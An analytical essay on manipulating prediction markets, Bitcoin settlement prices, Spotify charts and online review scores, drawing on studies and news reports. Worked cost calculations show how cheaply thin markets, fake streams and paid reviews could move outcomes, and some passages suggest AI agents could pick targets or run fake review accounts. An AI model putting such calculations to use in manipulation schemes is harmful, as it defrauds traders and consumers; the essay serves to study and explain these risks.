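Kalshi says traders quickly undo attempts to push its odds. In Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, the company cites its own study of a market on the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary. A trader bet more than a million dollars on Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate, and Kalshi said the money moved the odds for only nine seconds.

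The article does not give the size of the move or Kalshi's criteria for deciding that the odds had recovered. If the trader bought in small amounts from a deep order book, the odds may never have moved far. A quick recovery from a one-point move is much less impressive than one from a twenty-point move.

The claim is believable for a busy market, because new offers quickly replace the ones that a large buyer takes. *When Predictions Become News* gives an example from Kalshi's order book in December 2025. Buying every contract offered at 30 to 33 cents on JD Vance winning the next presidential election would have cost a little over $30,000, and the author expected other traders to reverse the move at once. By Tsang and Yang's formula, the same three-point move would have taken about $270,000 of net purchases even when the 2024 market was thinnest. The two figures come from different markets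 and measure different things. Clearing the order book moves the price for a moment, whereas Tsang and Yang's hourly data include the new offers that follow.

In a thin market, few people are waiting to make those offers. The same essay contrasts Vance's contract with one on the 2028 Senate race in Ohio, which had far fewer contracts on offer and a wide gap between the best buying and selling prices. Even Kalshi's general counsel promised a quick recovery only in highly liquid markets. Most of Polymarket's congressional markets had not reached $10,000 in total volume, so a million-dollar test there is hard to imagine. Despite its unusual currency, the Manifold experiment is better evidence about such markets. In that experiment, three-quarters of the average shock remained after a week.

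Even a quick recovery only returns the price to what the other traders believed. Shortly before the Los Angeles primary, Kalshi reported a 78% chance that Pratt would reach the runoff, but he finished third. A candidate with a 78% chance should fail about one time in five, so one miss is weak evidence that the odds were wrong. But DeFi Rate's *Pratt Falls to Third in LA Mayor Race* argues that traders had overrated a celebrity with Trump's backing. If so, the price the market returned to after nine seconds may itself have been too high.

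False information can affect prices for longer than money can. After an invented poll in August 2026 favoured Mayor Karen Bass, her Polymarket contract rose from 61 to 70 cents within days, according to The American Prospect, though her Kalshi contract rose by only about three cents.

### How much money a biased trader needs

Smart and colleagues simulated how the size of a distortion depends on a trader's wealth. In each round, a hundred ordinary bettors received a noisy estimate of the true state of an election, updated their valuations and traded. The researchers then added a "whale", a much richer bettor who always valued the contract about 10 points too high. They varied the whale's wealth and ran the simulation 100 times at each level. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error.

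A short derivation explains where the error comes from. In a simplified version of the model, a bettor with budget *B* who values the contract at *V* wants to buy *B*(*V* − *m*)/(*m*(1 − *m*)) contracts at price *m*. A negative number means selling. Suppose the whale has a share ρ of the money and values the contract at *W*, while everyone else values it at the true chance η. The price stops moving when purchases and sales balance:

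(1 − ρ)(η − *m*) + ρ(*W* − *m*) = 0

Rearranging gives

*m* − η = ρ(*W* − η)

The price error is the whale's share of the money times the error in its valuation. A whale that has 40% of the money and values the contract 10 points too high raises the price by 4 points. The 40% threshold therefore depends on how biased the whale is. A partisan who keeps buying as if a candidate's chance were 90% when it is 50% could cause the same 4-point error with 10% of the money.

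The error lasts only while the whale has money left to support the price. Better-informed bettors earned more when a whale was present, which is consistent with the argument that manipulation is self-defeating. The simulation's rounds don't correspond to seconds or days, so they can't be used to check Kalshi's nine-second figure.

Smart and colleagues also tested herding, in which bettors move their valuations towards the market price. Against a whale with 30% of the money, weak or moderate herding made little difference to the recovery. When the bettors adopted the market price completely, the error faded more slowly and the price began to oscillate. Each bettor then valued the contract at the previous round's price, without using any information about the election, so they all wanted to sell after a rise and buy after a fall.

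In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation, by contrast, strong but incomplete herding already prevented most of the recovery. One likely reason is that Smart and colleagues gave every bettor fresh and fairly accurate information in each round. That assumption is reasonable for a presidential race with daily polls, but much less so for a market on one district's margin of victory, where there may be no new information for weeks.

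The simulated bettors followed fixed rules, but the formula would also apply to AI agents that have different owners but make the same mistake. If agents built on the same model manage 30% of the money and overrate a candidate by 10 points, the price will be about 3 points too high, even without a manipulator. In a separate test without a whale, Smart and colleagues gave all the bettors a bias in the same direction, and the market became less accurate as the bias grew. Differences in wealth and attitudes to risk had little effect.

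### Whether odds change coverage, donations or votes

Odds affect what people publish. Kalshi and Polymarket have hired hundreds of influencers to share their odds, according to Semafor, and the Los Angeles primary showed how sharing odds can go wrong. With 78% of the votes counted, Pratt still led Nithya Raman for second place by 27.3% to 26.2%, but Kalshi's odds gave him a 1% chance of advancing, apparently because traders expected the remaining ballots to favour Raman.

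Some influencers took the falling odds as a sign of fraud. One of them, David Freeman, asked "Is CA cheating to get Spencer Pratt out?" above a Kalshi post about the odds. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) notes that a small label marked the post as a paid partnership. Raman did overtake Pratt, as the traders had expected. False claims of fraud can spread without anyone manipulating the price, though a manipulator could try to move the odds deliberately to prompt them.

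People have long tried to use election markets for publicity. Before the Berlin state election of 1999, the local headquarters of the Free Democratic Party emailed its members and asked them to buy the party's contracts on a newspaper's market. *When Predictions Become News* quotes the email, which said that many citizens regarded the price "as a result of opinion polls". But a jump in the odds doesn't always attract attention. In October 2012, long before television networks had agreements with prediction markets, a large order on the Intrade exchange raised Mitt Romney's price from under 41 cents to almost 49. The price soon fell back, and the media barely noticed.

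There is less evidence on whether odds affect donations. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that the races with the most betting also tended to attract the most donations and media attention. Close, famous contests may attract all three, so this does not show that odds bring in money. Levy reports that election officials worry about an effect on fundraising, but gives no measurement of one. To measure it, researchers would need to compare donations after changes in the odds that had nothing to do with the race, such as those caused by the random trades on Manifold.

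Higher odds might attract voters to the likely winner or make that candidate's supporters complacent. *When Predictions Become News* reviews several studies of turnout:

- After a Massachusetts legislative race ended in a tie, Enos and Fowler told randomly chosen voters about the tie before the election was held again. Turnout barely changed.
- Gerber and colleagues showed voters different poll results in large field experiments. The voters changed their beliefs about how close the race was, but few changed whether they voted.
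- In Swiss referendums, widely reported close polls seem to have raised turnout by a few percentage points.

The author concludes that any effect of odds is probably small and would matter mainly in extremely close elections. That seems right for turnout, but the studies used polls or past results rather than market odds, and they mostly tested whether people voted at all. They provide less evidence about early primaries, where Eric Zitzewitz thought the risk was probably greatest.

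Joshua Mitts, a law professor, told Levy that a candidate in a small local race could instead encourage people to buy contracts on the candidate's victory, which would give them a financial reason to vote. This would work without changing anyone's opinion of who was ahead, but Mitts considers it somewhat abstract because the reward would have to be large enough to matter.

### What the trading records show about bots

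Polymarket's public records identify wallets but not who or what controls them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective left open whether the ten largest wallets in its analysis belonged to "super forecasters, financial whales or bots". Those wallets bet on 426 races, which is consistent with a program that posts offers in hundreds of markets, but a person or team could also have placed the bets over several months.

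The 2024 records are similarly ambiguous. Tsang and Yang found that 19.4% of traders had dealt in both "yes" and "no" contracts on both Trump and Harris, which fits market makers and people hedging their bets, who often use software. Yet activity among the top 10% of traders peaked during US market hours, which suggests human schedules. Programs that respond to human trading would also be busiest then.

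Kalshi's figure of nine seconds, if accurate, is better evidence that programs did much of the correcting, as they probably did. Few people could notice a price change, decide that it was unjustified and place an order so quickly. The programs needn't have been AI agents, since a simple script can post new offers near the old price without understanding anything about Los Angeles politics. An AI agent that had read the latest news would leave the same kind of record, with a time, a price and an amount, so you can't tell from these records alone how much of the trading AI agents do.

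Polymarket had about 2,600 congressional markets in the August data. If $100 could move the price five cents in 69% of those with under $10,000 of volume, an operator using AI agents to watch thin markets would have had roughly 1,500 to choose from. Moving all of them once would cost about $150,000, compared with $20 million for the same move in the presidential market of October 2024. Some of the 1,500 had already closed, and hardly anyone reads the odds in many of the others, so the operator would do better to have the agents look for the few markets that a local reporter or a campaign might quote, and spend the money there.

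## Bets settled by a Bitcoin price or a song chart that traders can push

A trader who pushes up a contract's price still has to find a buyer, but one who moves the price or chart that settles the contract can collect the payout. Traders can therefore attack a contract even when its own price is hard to move. In 2026, people seem to have done this with the price of Bitcoin, and possibly with Spotify's daily chart of the most popular songs in the United States.

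### Why a small bet can move a large source

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at $80,000 or more. With ten seconds left, the price is $79,990, and a trader holds 10,000 contracts. The trader buys $1 million of Bitcoin, about 12.5 coins, which lifts the price over the threshold. A minute later, the trader sells the coins for an average of $20 less each, losing $250. If the purchase raised the chance of collecting $10,000 from 40% to 70%, it added $3,000 to the trader's expected payout.

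Exchange fees of 0.1% of each trade would reduce the profit by $2,000, so the scheme suits traders who pay low fees. The cost depends on how far the price is from the threshold and how much trades move it in the last few seconds, and hardly at all on the size of the Bitcoin market as a whole.

Bets can also be settled by something that isn't traded, such as a person's own actions. In February 2026, the former congressman George Santos bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. According to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), he then made public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading, to move the price. He made a profit of $17,839.57. Kalshi banned him permanently and fined him $71,356, about four times that amount.

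Other contracts depend on scores that strangers can influence. People have bet on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, and on "mindshare", an AI-generated score of online popularity. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* reports that mindshare was so easy to manipulate that its makers changed the ranking system twice before Kalshi and Polymarket took bets on it.

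### The last ten seconds of a Bitcoin contract

Polymarket launched its five-minute Bitcoin contract on February 12, 2026. The contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the window is at least as high as at the start, and a new one opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August, the contract settled on a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu, examines 16,073 of these windows, up to April 8.

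A push on Binance, the largest exchange, can move the source even though it combines prices from many exchanges. Traders who profit from price differences keep the exchanges in line with one another, so the push soon reaches the rest. In the median window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Half of all windows ended within 0.066% of the starting price, so a small push could often change the result.

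After the launch, one-sided trading on Binance rose sharply in the last ten seconds of each window. Dai, Jia and Yu measured the gap between purchases and sales, in either direction, and compared the last ten seconds with the rest of the window. By this measure, the final burst was 50% larger than in the summer of 2025, before Polymarket had any of these short contracts. The extra trading was concentrated in windows where it could change the outcome. In the 6% of windows when the contract cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left, the final increase was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

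In the close windows, about a quarter of the final price move also reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. There was no such reversal before the launch. If traders had been reacting to news, the price should have stayed where they moved it.

To find the most likely cases of manipulation, the researchers divided the net trading in each window's last ten seconds by the typical amount for a ten-second period earlier in the same window. They classed the tenth of windows with the highest ratios, 1,613 in all, as manipulated. The ratio in these windows was at least 16. A disproportionate share of them occurred at night and on weekends, when there is less trading and moving the price costs less.

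A burst often favoured the side that was behind, and that side then won far more often than usual:

| Underdog's chance according to the contract price, ten seconds before the end | Underdog's win rate when the burst favoured it | Underdog's win rate in other windows |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 65% | 41% |
| 30–40% | 68% | 29% |
| 20–30% | 54% | 18% |
| 10–20% | 54% | 9% |
| Under 10% | 34% | 1% |

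These win rates don't prove intent, since a large genuine order in the last seconds would also overturn some results. In the most lopsided windows, 304 bursts went against the favourite and 300 went with it. A manipulator has little reason to pay to help a side that is already winning, so some of the 1,613 bursts were probably ordinary trades. The timing of the surge and its concentration in close windows are harder to explain as ordinary trading.

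### Manipulation or hedging

The most plausible innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker that has sold "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, so it may buy Bitcoin to offset that loss. Its purchases could push the price over the threshold even if the market maker didn't intend that.

Dai, Jia and Yu give two reasons to doubt that hedging explains the bursts. When one side is almost certain to win, a small change in the price of Bitcoin barely affects the contract's value, so the market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet when a burst went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost about a third of the time. Hedging might have added to a push once the price was back near the threshold, but it can't easily explain how the push began.

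The other reason is timing. Market makers built up their exposure gradually during the window, so they should have bought Bitcoin gradually too. Instead, net buying on Binance was about zero after 215 of the 300 seconds, and about $1.7 million of net buying came in the last ten seconds. This argument is somewhat weaker, because a market maker could put off hedging until it knew the result would be close.

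### Who gained the $8.2 million

Polymarket's public records show what each wallet won and lost. The researchers labelled 821 of about 243,000 wallets as manipulators. Together these wallets gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, or $5,096 per window, and roughly broke even in the other windows. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the manipulated windows, and all other traders lost $7.6 million.

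The $8.2 million estimate is less certain than the trading pattern on Binance. A wallet counted as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. With so many wallets, some would have met this test by luck, and lucky bettors would also tend to break even in other windows. Since each trader's gain is another's loss, removing the biggest winners leaves a group that lost money, however the winners made theirs. The estimate also leaves out Polymarket's fees and the cost of the trades on Binance, and no public record links the winning bettors to those trades.

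### Why ordinary buyers lose in the model

Someone who bets against a manipulator obviously risks losing. The model in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* shows that the mere possibility of manipulation can also hurt ordinary buyers when no manipulator is present. It has two markets, one for the asset and one for the contract, each with a dealer who tries to break even. The asset is equally likely to be worth $1 above or $1 below the contract's threshold. Trading then goes as follows:

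1. Somebody buys an "up" contract for 50 cents. The dealers see the purchase but can't tell whether the buyer is a manipulator.
2. An order for the asset arrives. There is a 30% chance that it comes from someone who knows the true value, and otherwise it is random. A purchase therefore raises the price to 30 cents above the threshold, and a sale lowers it to 30 cents below.
3. One more order can arrive before settlement. If the contract buyer is a manipulator, only the manipulator can trade now. Otherwise the order is like the one in step 2.
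4. The contract pays $1 if the closing price, plus a random error of up to 10 cents either way, is above the threshold.

Without manipulators, a sale followed by a purchase returns the price to the threshold, and the contract has a 50% chance of paying. But if the buyer of the contract might be a manipulator, the late purchase might be an attempt to push the price up, so the asset dealer raises the price by less. With these numbers, a manipulator makes about 4% of the contract purchases, and the price stops 2.6 cents below the threshold. The random error still gives the contract a 37% chance of paying.

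| Orders for the asset | How often an ordinary buyer faces them | Chance of payment without manipulators | Chance of payment when the buyer might be one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, purchase | 27.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Purchase, sale | 22.75% | 50% | 50% |
| Sale, purchase | 22.75% | 50% | 37% |
| Sale, sale | 27.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 50% | 47% |

The ordinary buyer therefore pays 50 cents for a contract worth 47. The contract dealer can't lower the price to compensate, because the "down" contract has the same problem. If each cost 48 cents, anyone could buy one of each for 96 cents and collect $1 for certain.

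The manipulator does better by choosing when to push. If the first order was a purchase, the contract will pay without a push. If it was a sale, the manipulator buys the asset for, on average, about 27 cents more than it is worth, for a 37% chance of $1. Overall, the manipulator expects to make about 5 cents per contract. Pushing more often would be less profitable because the asset dealer would expect it and move the price even less.

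With these numbers, nearly three-quarters of the ordinary buyers' loss goes to the contract dealer, a fifth pays for the pushes, and only about 7% is the manipulator's profit. The $7.6 million in the Polymarket data mostly reflects a more direct loss, to traders whose winning bets a push may have turned into losing ones. The subtler loss is harder to check for, because market makers, who earned $3.1 million in the other windows, would probably have earned money there without any manipulation.

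### Longer windows and average prices

In the model, a push can change the result only if earlier purchases and sales nearly balance. If a push could change the result of half the contracts after one order, it could change about 15% after ten orders and 1% after fifty, because informed traders gradually move the price away from the threshold. Contracts that run longer therefore give a manipulator fewer chances.

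Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract settled on the same kind of price reading and was the most heavily traded contract of this type before the five-minute version launched. At its closing times, the final burst of trading on Binance grew by only 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards.

The other remedy is to settle on an average price. Bloomberg reported on the study in July, and on August 7 Polymarket switched to a 30-second average for the five-minute contract, and a week later to a 60-second average. A ten-second push moves a 60-second average by a sixth as much as it moves the price. To raise the average by 0.01%, a manipulator has to raise the price by 0.06% for ten seconds, or keep it 0.01% too high for the whole minute while other people trade against it.

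Dai, Jia and Yu compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule. Before the switch, when a burst went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 27% of the time. Afterwards it lost 2.5% of the time, about the same as without a burst. Part of that drop is expected because a late burst has less effect on an average. The change in trading is stronger evidence of manipulation. The extra trading at the end of close windows disappeared, as expected if traders had been using it to move the settlement price. Hedgers would also have traded less in the last ten seconds, but they should then have traded more in close windows earlier in the minute, and the researchers did not find this.

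The 921 wallets that met the test for manipulators before the switch had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. Under the new rule they made $8,000. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because traders who win by luck rarely keep winning.

Some traditional exchanges already use similar protections. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on an average over the last 30 or 60 seconds, and Nasdaq's new yes-or-no options on its main index settle on the closing auction, which combines orders from many traders.

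### How "Earrings" reached number one

The fullest account of the Spotify case is *‘The Whistleblower’ Explains*, by the trader Caleb Davies (2026). Davies lost $4,500 on the contract and wants Kalshi to repay traders who lost money, so he isn't neutral, but news reports confirm the main events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27–28 | Songs by Olivia Dean and Drake gained streams unexpectedly, and only in the United States. |
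| June 29 | Davies warned Spotify and Kalshi, and asked Kalshi to delay payment. That day, US streams of Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" rose by about 70%. |
| June 30 | Spotify published the chart for June 29 with "Earrings" in first place. Davies wrote to Kalshi again. Kalshi replied about six hours later, then paid the winners within minutes. |
| July 1 | Spotify removed 523,000 streams, without which the song would have been fourth. |

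In Kalshi's last reply, its head of enforcement wrote that only Spotify could tell whether the streams were genuine, and that other people had suggested plausible reasons for the rise. Spotify told reporters that the streams did not come from genuine listeners, according to CBS News' *Spotify removes streams of No. 1 song after suspicious Kalshi bets* (2026).

Journalists described the contract differently. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026) says it was a bet on the most-streamed song of June and had attracted about $3 million in trading. But under the rules in Robinhood's *Who will have a #1 song on Spotify USA in June*, a page where customers could buy the contract, it paid if an artist topped any daily US chart during the month. Davies and Garbage Day describe the same contract.

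The daily version also makes more sense. If fake streams explain the whole 70% rise, "Earrings" normally had about 750,000 US streams a day, or more than 22 million a month. Another 523,000 streams would have added only about 2% to the monthly total, but they were enough to win one day. A contract that pays for any daily win is easier to manipulate than one that settles on an average, because a manipulator can choose the easiest of thirty days.

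The return on a winning bet depended on when the bettor bought. Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* reports that Todd's chances were below 3% before the surge and that the payout was roughly 30 times the stake. At another time, Robinhood's page showed a price of 27 cents, so a winning bet made then would have returned less than four times the stake.

### What links the streams to a bettor

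Nobody has publicly proved that a bettor bought the streams. According to Davies, the total value of open contracts on Todd rose from $2,000 to over $70,000 in the days before the surge, while contracts on other unlikely artists did not increase. That is suspicious, but Kalshi does not publish who holds its contracts, and it told Davies that it had seen no evidence of traders suspiciously benefiting.

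Davies also found a Polymarket account that held more than 100,000 contracts on Dean and 20,000 on Drake, the two artists whose songs had risen earlier. He traced it to someone who had once advertised a service for boosting streams. Polymarket had no contract on Todd, so the account could not have profited there from "Earrings". Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams* treats the claim against Kalshi traders as an unconfirmed accusation. Nothing suggests that Todd or his label was involved.

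### A break-even sum for a fake number one

Nobody has reported what the streams cost, so suppose that a seller charges $3 per thousand. At that price, 523,000 streams cost $1,569. Suppose also that a bettor pays an average of 5 cents per contract, and that there is a 50% chance that the song reaches first place and the platform pays before anyone corrects the count. The expected gain is 45 cents per contract, so the bettor needs

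$1,569 / (0.50 − 0.05) ≈ 3,490 contracts

to break even, ignoring any penalty. The contracts themselves would cost only about $175.

The increase in open contracts that Davies reported equals about 68,000 contracts at $1 each. Someone who bought the winning side of all of them at an average of 5 cents would expect to gain $30,600 before paying for the streams. The scheme would be profitable at up to 5.9 cents per stream, almost twenty times the assumed price. If the contracts cost an average of 27 cents, the limit would be 3 cents per stream.

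The bet also gets around one of Spotify's defences. Spotify doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fake, so someone who fakes streams to earn royalties gets nothing if the company notices within the month or so before payment. The prediction market pays a bettor, who needs the fake streams to remain in Spotify's count only until the market pays out.

"Earrings" suited such a scheme because it had been in the top five for weeks and didn't need to climb far, yet bettors thought it very unlikely to reach first place. But the 70% jump was easy to notice. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) suggests that someone could do the same thing more carefully without getting caught, and may already have done so.

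### Why the corrections came too late

| | Bitcoin contracts | "Earrings" |
|---|---|---|
| What had to change | The price, often by a few hundredths of a percent | One day's US streams, by up to 523,000 |
| Main cost | Trading losses and fees on a large purchase or sale | Fake streams, at an unknown price |
| How long the false number had to last | Until a single reading at the end of the window | Until Kalshi paid, the day after the streams |
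| Correction | Part of the move reversed within ten seconds, after settlement | Spotify removed the streams the day after payment |

Manipulating the price of Bitcoin takes far more capital than manipulating a song chart, but the manipulator gets most of it back by selling the coins. Money spent on fake streams can't be recovered, although the total may be small. Extra accounts help to move the chart, because it is based on counts, but they don't help to move the price of Bitcoin.

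Neither case is known to involve AI agents acting on their own. Spotify found that bots generated some of the "Earrings" streams, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*. Programs probably also placed many of the last-second Bitcoin trades, but that requires only an ordinary script that watches a clock and a price. AI agents could be more useful for choosing targets, for example by reading thousands of contract rules to find settlement sources that are cheap to manipulate and platforms that pay out quickly.

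An average would help less with the chart than with Bitcoin, unless the contract covered a much longer period, because fake streams stay in the count until somebody investigates them, rather than disappearing after a few seconds. Davies argues that Kalshi should have closed trading and delayed payment until Spotify had checked the count. Making the winners wait doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle, since Kalshi had taken three days to pay out on Olivia Rodrigo's number one earlier in June, and more than a week on Michael Jackson's.

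But if exchanges delayed payment whenever a losing trader complained, traders would have a reason to complain about every loss. Exchanges could avoid this by setting a fixed waiting period for all chart contracts, or by pausing payment when a song's streams rise by an extraordinary amount. Kalshi said on June 9 that it had begun scoring markets for manipulation risk, so it could have required longer waits for the riskiest ones.

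Waiting also works only if the contract specifies which version of the number counts. According to Davies, Spotify corrected the song's total but never revises its daily charts, so "Earrings" would still have been the official number one for June 29 if Kalshi had waited a month. The contract would have had to exclude streams that Spotify later removed. Spotify plans additional checks before it publishes the charts, which would also protect people who use them without betting.

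## Review scores and leaderboard votes

The fake streams behind "Earrings" had to stay in Spotify's count for only a day, but a fake review can stay in a product's score for months and influence the customers who rate it later. The number of fake reviews a manipulator needs depends mostly on how many people have already rated the product.

### How many reviews move an average

Suppose a product has *m* reviews averaging *a* stars. Rearranging the earlier formula for false ratings gives the number of five-star reviews, *k*, that a seller needs to raise the average to *b*:

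*k* = *m*(*b* − *a*)/(5 − *b*)

A product with 50 reviews averaging 3.8 stars needs 50 × 0.4/0.8 = 25 new five-star reviews to reach 4.2. With 5,000 reviews and the same average, it would need 2,500. The last few tenths of a star take the most reviews, and the product with 50 reviews would need 100 new five-star reviews, rather than 25, to reach 4.6.

New and little-reviewed products are the equivalent of thin markets. One more five-star review raises a product's average rating by (5 − *a*)/(*m* + 1), where *a* is the current average and *m* is the number of existing reviews. This increase is the equivalent of price impact. For a product averaging 3.8 stars, it is 0.24 stars if the product has four reviews and 0.0024 stars if it has 499.

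A small change in an average rating can matter if it crosses a threshold. In a survey by Clutch, a business directory, 72% of respondents said they would walk away from a product or service whose average fell below four stars. A seller with 50 reviews averaging 3.9 needs only five more five-star reviews to reach 4.0.

Lowering a good score takes fewer reviews than raising a mediocre one, because one star is much further from the average than five. A competitor could lower the average of 50 reviews from 4.2 to 3.8 by adding eight one-star reviews, while raising it from 3.8 to 4.2 would take 25 five-star reviews if there were also 50 reviews to start with.

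### What one false vote does to later voters

The formula counts only the manipulator's own reviews. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested whether a false vote also changes how other people vote. They used a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. In an experiment covering 101,281 comments over five months, they gave randomly chosen comments a single false vote and compared them with comments they had left alone.

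The next person to view a comment with a false up vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments had final ratings 25% higher on average. False down votes attracted some further down votes, but enough users responded with up votes to cancel the effect, according to MIT News.

By contrast, Camerer's racetrack bettors did not, on balance, follow false bets. A bettor who copies a false signal can lose money, whereas copying a vote costs nothing. Voting also has no equivalent of the traders who profit by correcting a price, so the users who cancelled the false down votes did it for free.

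The herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site. Product ratings may also behave differently, because a buyer whose kettle has broken has better evidence of its quality than the published score.

### What sellers paid for Amazon reviews

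*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines Amazon sellers who paid real customers for positive reviews. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants searched private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. The groups were easy to find and had about 16,000 members on average. The assistants recorded about 1,500 products, and the researchers then tracked each product's reviews, price and sales rank.

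A recruited reviewer bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review about ten days later and received a refund through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the purchase was real, the review carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge.

For a product with price *P*, one review cost the seller

*P*(1 − λ + τ + *f* + *c*) + commission

Here λ is the seller's profit margin before fees, τ is sales tax (about 6.56%), *f* is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and *c* is Amazon's share of the sale (usually 8% or 15%). If a $25 product costs $15 to make and Amazon takes 8%, a review without a commission costs 25 × (0.6 + 0.0656 + 0.029 + 0.08), or $19.37. The 25 reviews in the first example would cost about $484. Each extra genuine sale earns the seller $8, so 61 of them would cover that cost.

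If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need more than 200 extra sales to break even. Fake reviews are therefore most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price.

An AI model can write a review for almost nothing, but the writing was never the main expense. Agents could save a seller more by running the accounts. The seller would no longer have to give products away to strangers and would lose only the postage, the tax and Amazon's share. The tax and Amazon's share come to $3.64 on the $25 product. Each account would still need a way to pay, a delivery address and a believable history.

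Only 94 of the products had been on Amazon for less than a month, but half had 45 reviews or fewer when the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers for them. Sales rose much more for products that had been listed for under four months and had eight reviews or fewer.

### The effect on sales

After recruitment of paid reviewers began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, although some of the buyers were the paid reviewers. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks.

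Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused all of the increase. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the deletion got little benefit from their fake reviews, but were otherwise similar to the rest. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account of the research, compares the two groups and estimates that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

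In the eight weeks after recruitment stopped, the weekly average rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars and the share of one-star reviews rose sharply, as genuine customers who had already bought the products reviewed them. This is evidence against the idea, which some economists had argued for, that good sellers might buy reviews as a kind of advertising to get a new product noticed. If that were the case, genuine customers should have continued to rate the products highly.

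Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. It mostly chose suspicious ones, but took more than 100 days on average to delete them. A product that sells 20 units a week would sell nearly 300 in that time.

### How many reviews AI models write

Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products through a detector made by Pangram, which sells such software. The detector classed 909 of them as AI-written with high confidence. Of these, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the human reviews, and 93% had the "Verified Purchase" badge.

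If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, those errors would account for nearly a third of the 909. But the true share of AI-written reviews may have grown since July 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. Spero also looked at best-sellers, whose scores are the hardest to change. Even if the AI-written reviews averaged half a star more than the others, a 3% share would raise the overall average by only 0.015 stars.

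An AI-written review can be genuine. Amazon and Trustpilot let customers use AI to describe a real experience, while Yelp wants reviewers to write their own text, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* An AI-text detector can't show whether a chatbot-written review came from a satisfied customer or from a seller posing as one.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 without using detectors. They compared reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. As a control group, they used reviews that Trustpilot had verified by linking them to a real transaction.

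After the ten dates, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. Most of the effect came from new models rather than lower prices. The effect was strongest for companies with the fewest and the most reviews.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack competitors. The costs fit this explanation, because an unverified review requires no purchase, whereas a verified Amazon review of a rival's product requires paying the rival full price. But genuine customers may also have used the new models to write complaints. The researchers found no significant change in the length or similarity of reviews, and they could not see who wrote them. The effect is also small, although they could not measure reviews that Trustpilot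 had removed or AI use that was already established before each date.

### Whether anyone can recognise them

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 300 people in the United Kingdom 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by an OpenAI model. The participants identified the source correctly 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and language models did no better. People tended to distrust positive reviews and were especially likely to believe fake negative ones, which is another advantage for anyone who wants to damage a competitor.

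Software trained to detect AI-written reviews can do much better under favourable conditions. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained a detector that achieved an F1 score of 99.98% on AI-written reviews similar to those it had learned from. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the AI-written texts and raises few false alarms. The score dropped on an outside collection that included news and Reddit posts as well as film reviews. A manipulator can use a model or writing style that the detector has never encountered.

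Platforms can also use evidence that readers don't have, such as when an account was created and what else it has reviewed. They report removing large numbers of reviews:

| Platform | Year | Reported removals |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2024 | More than 275 million fake reviews blocked or removed |
| Google | 2024 | 240 million reviews blocked or removed for breaking its rules |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 4.5 million reviews, 7% of the total |
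| Yelp | 2025 | 11% of reviews removed, and another 17% not recommended |

The first three figures come from Digital Commerce 360 (2026), and Yelp's comes from Thrive Agency, a marketing company. Yelp also filtered out nearly 500,000 reviews it suspected were written by AI, about 2% of the 22 million it received. None of these figures measures how many fake reviews the platforms missed.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

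On Arena, the leaderboard of AI models formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

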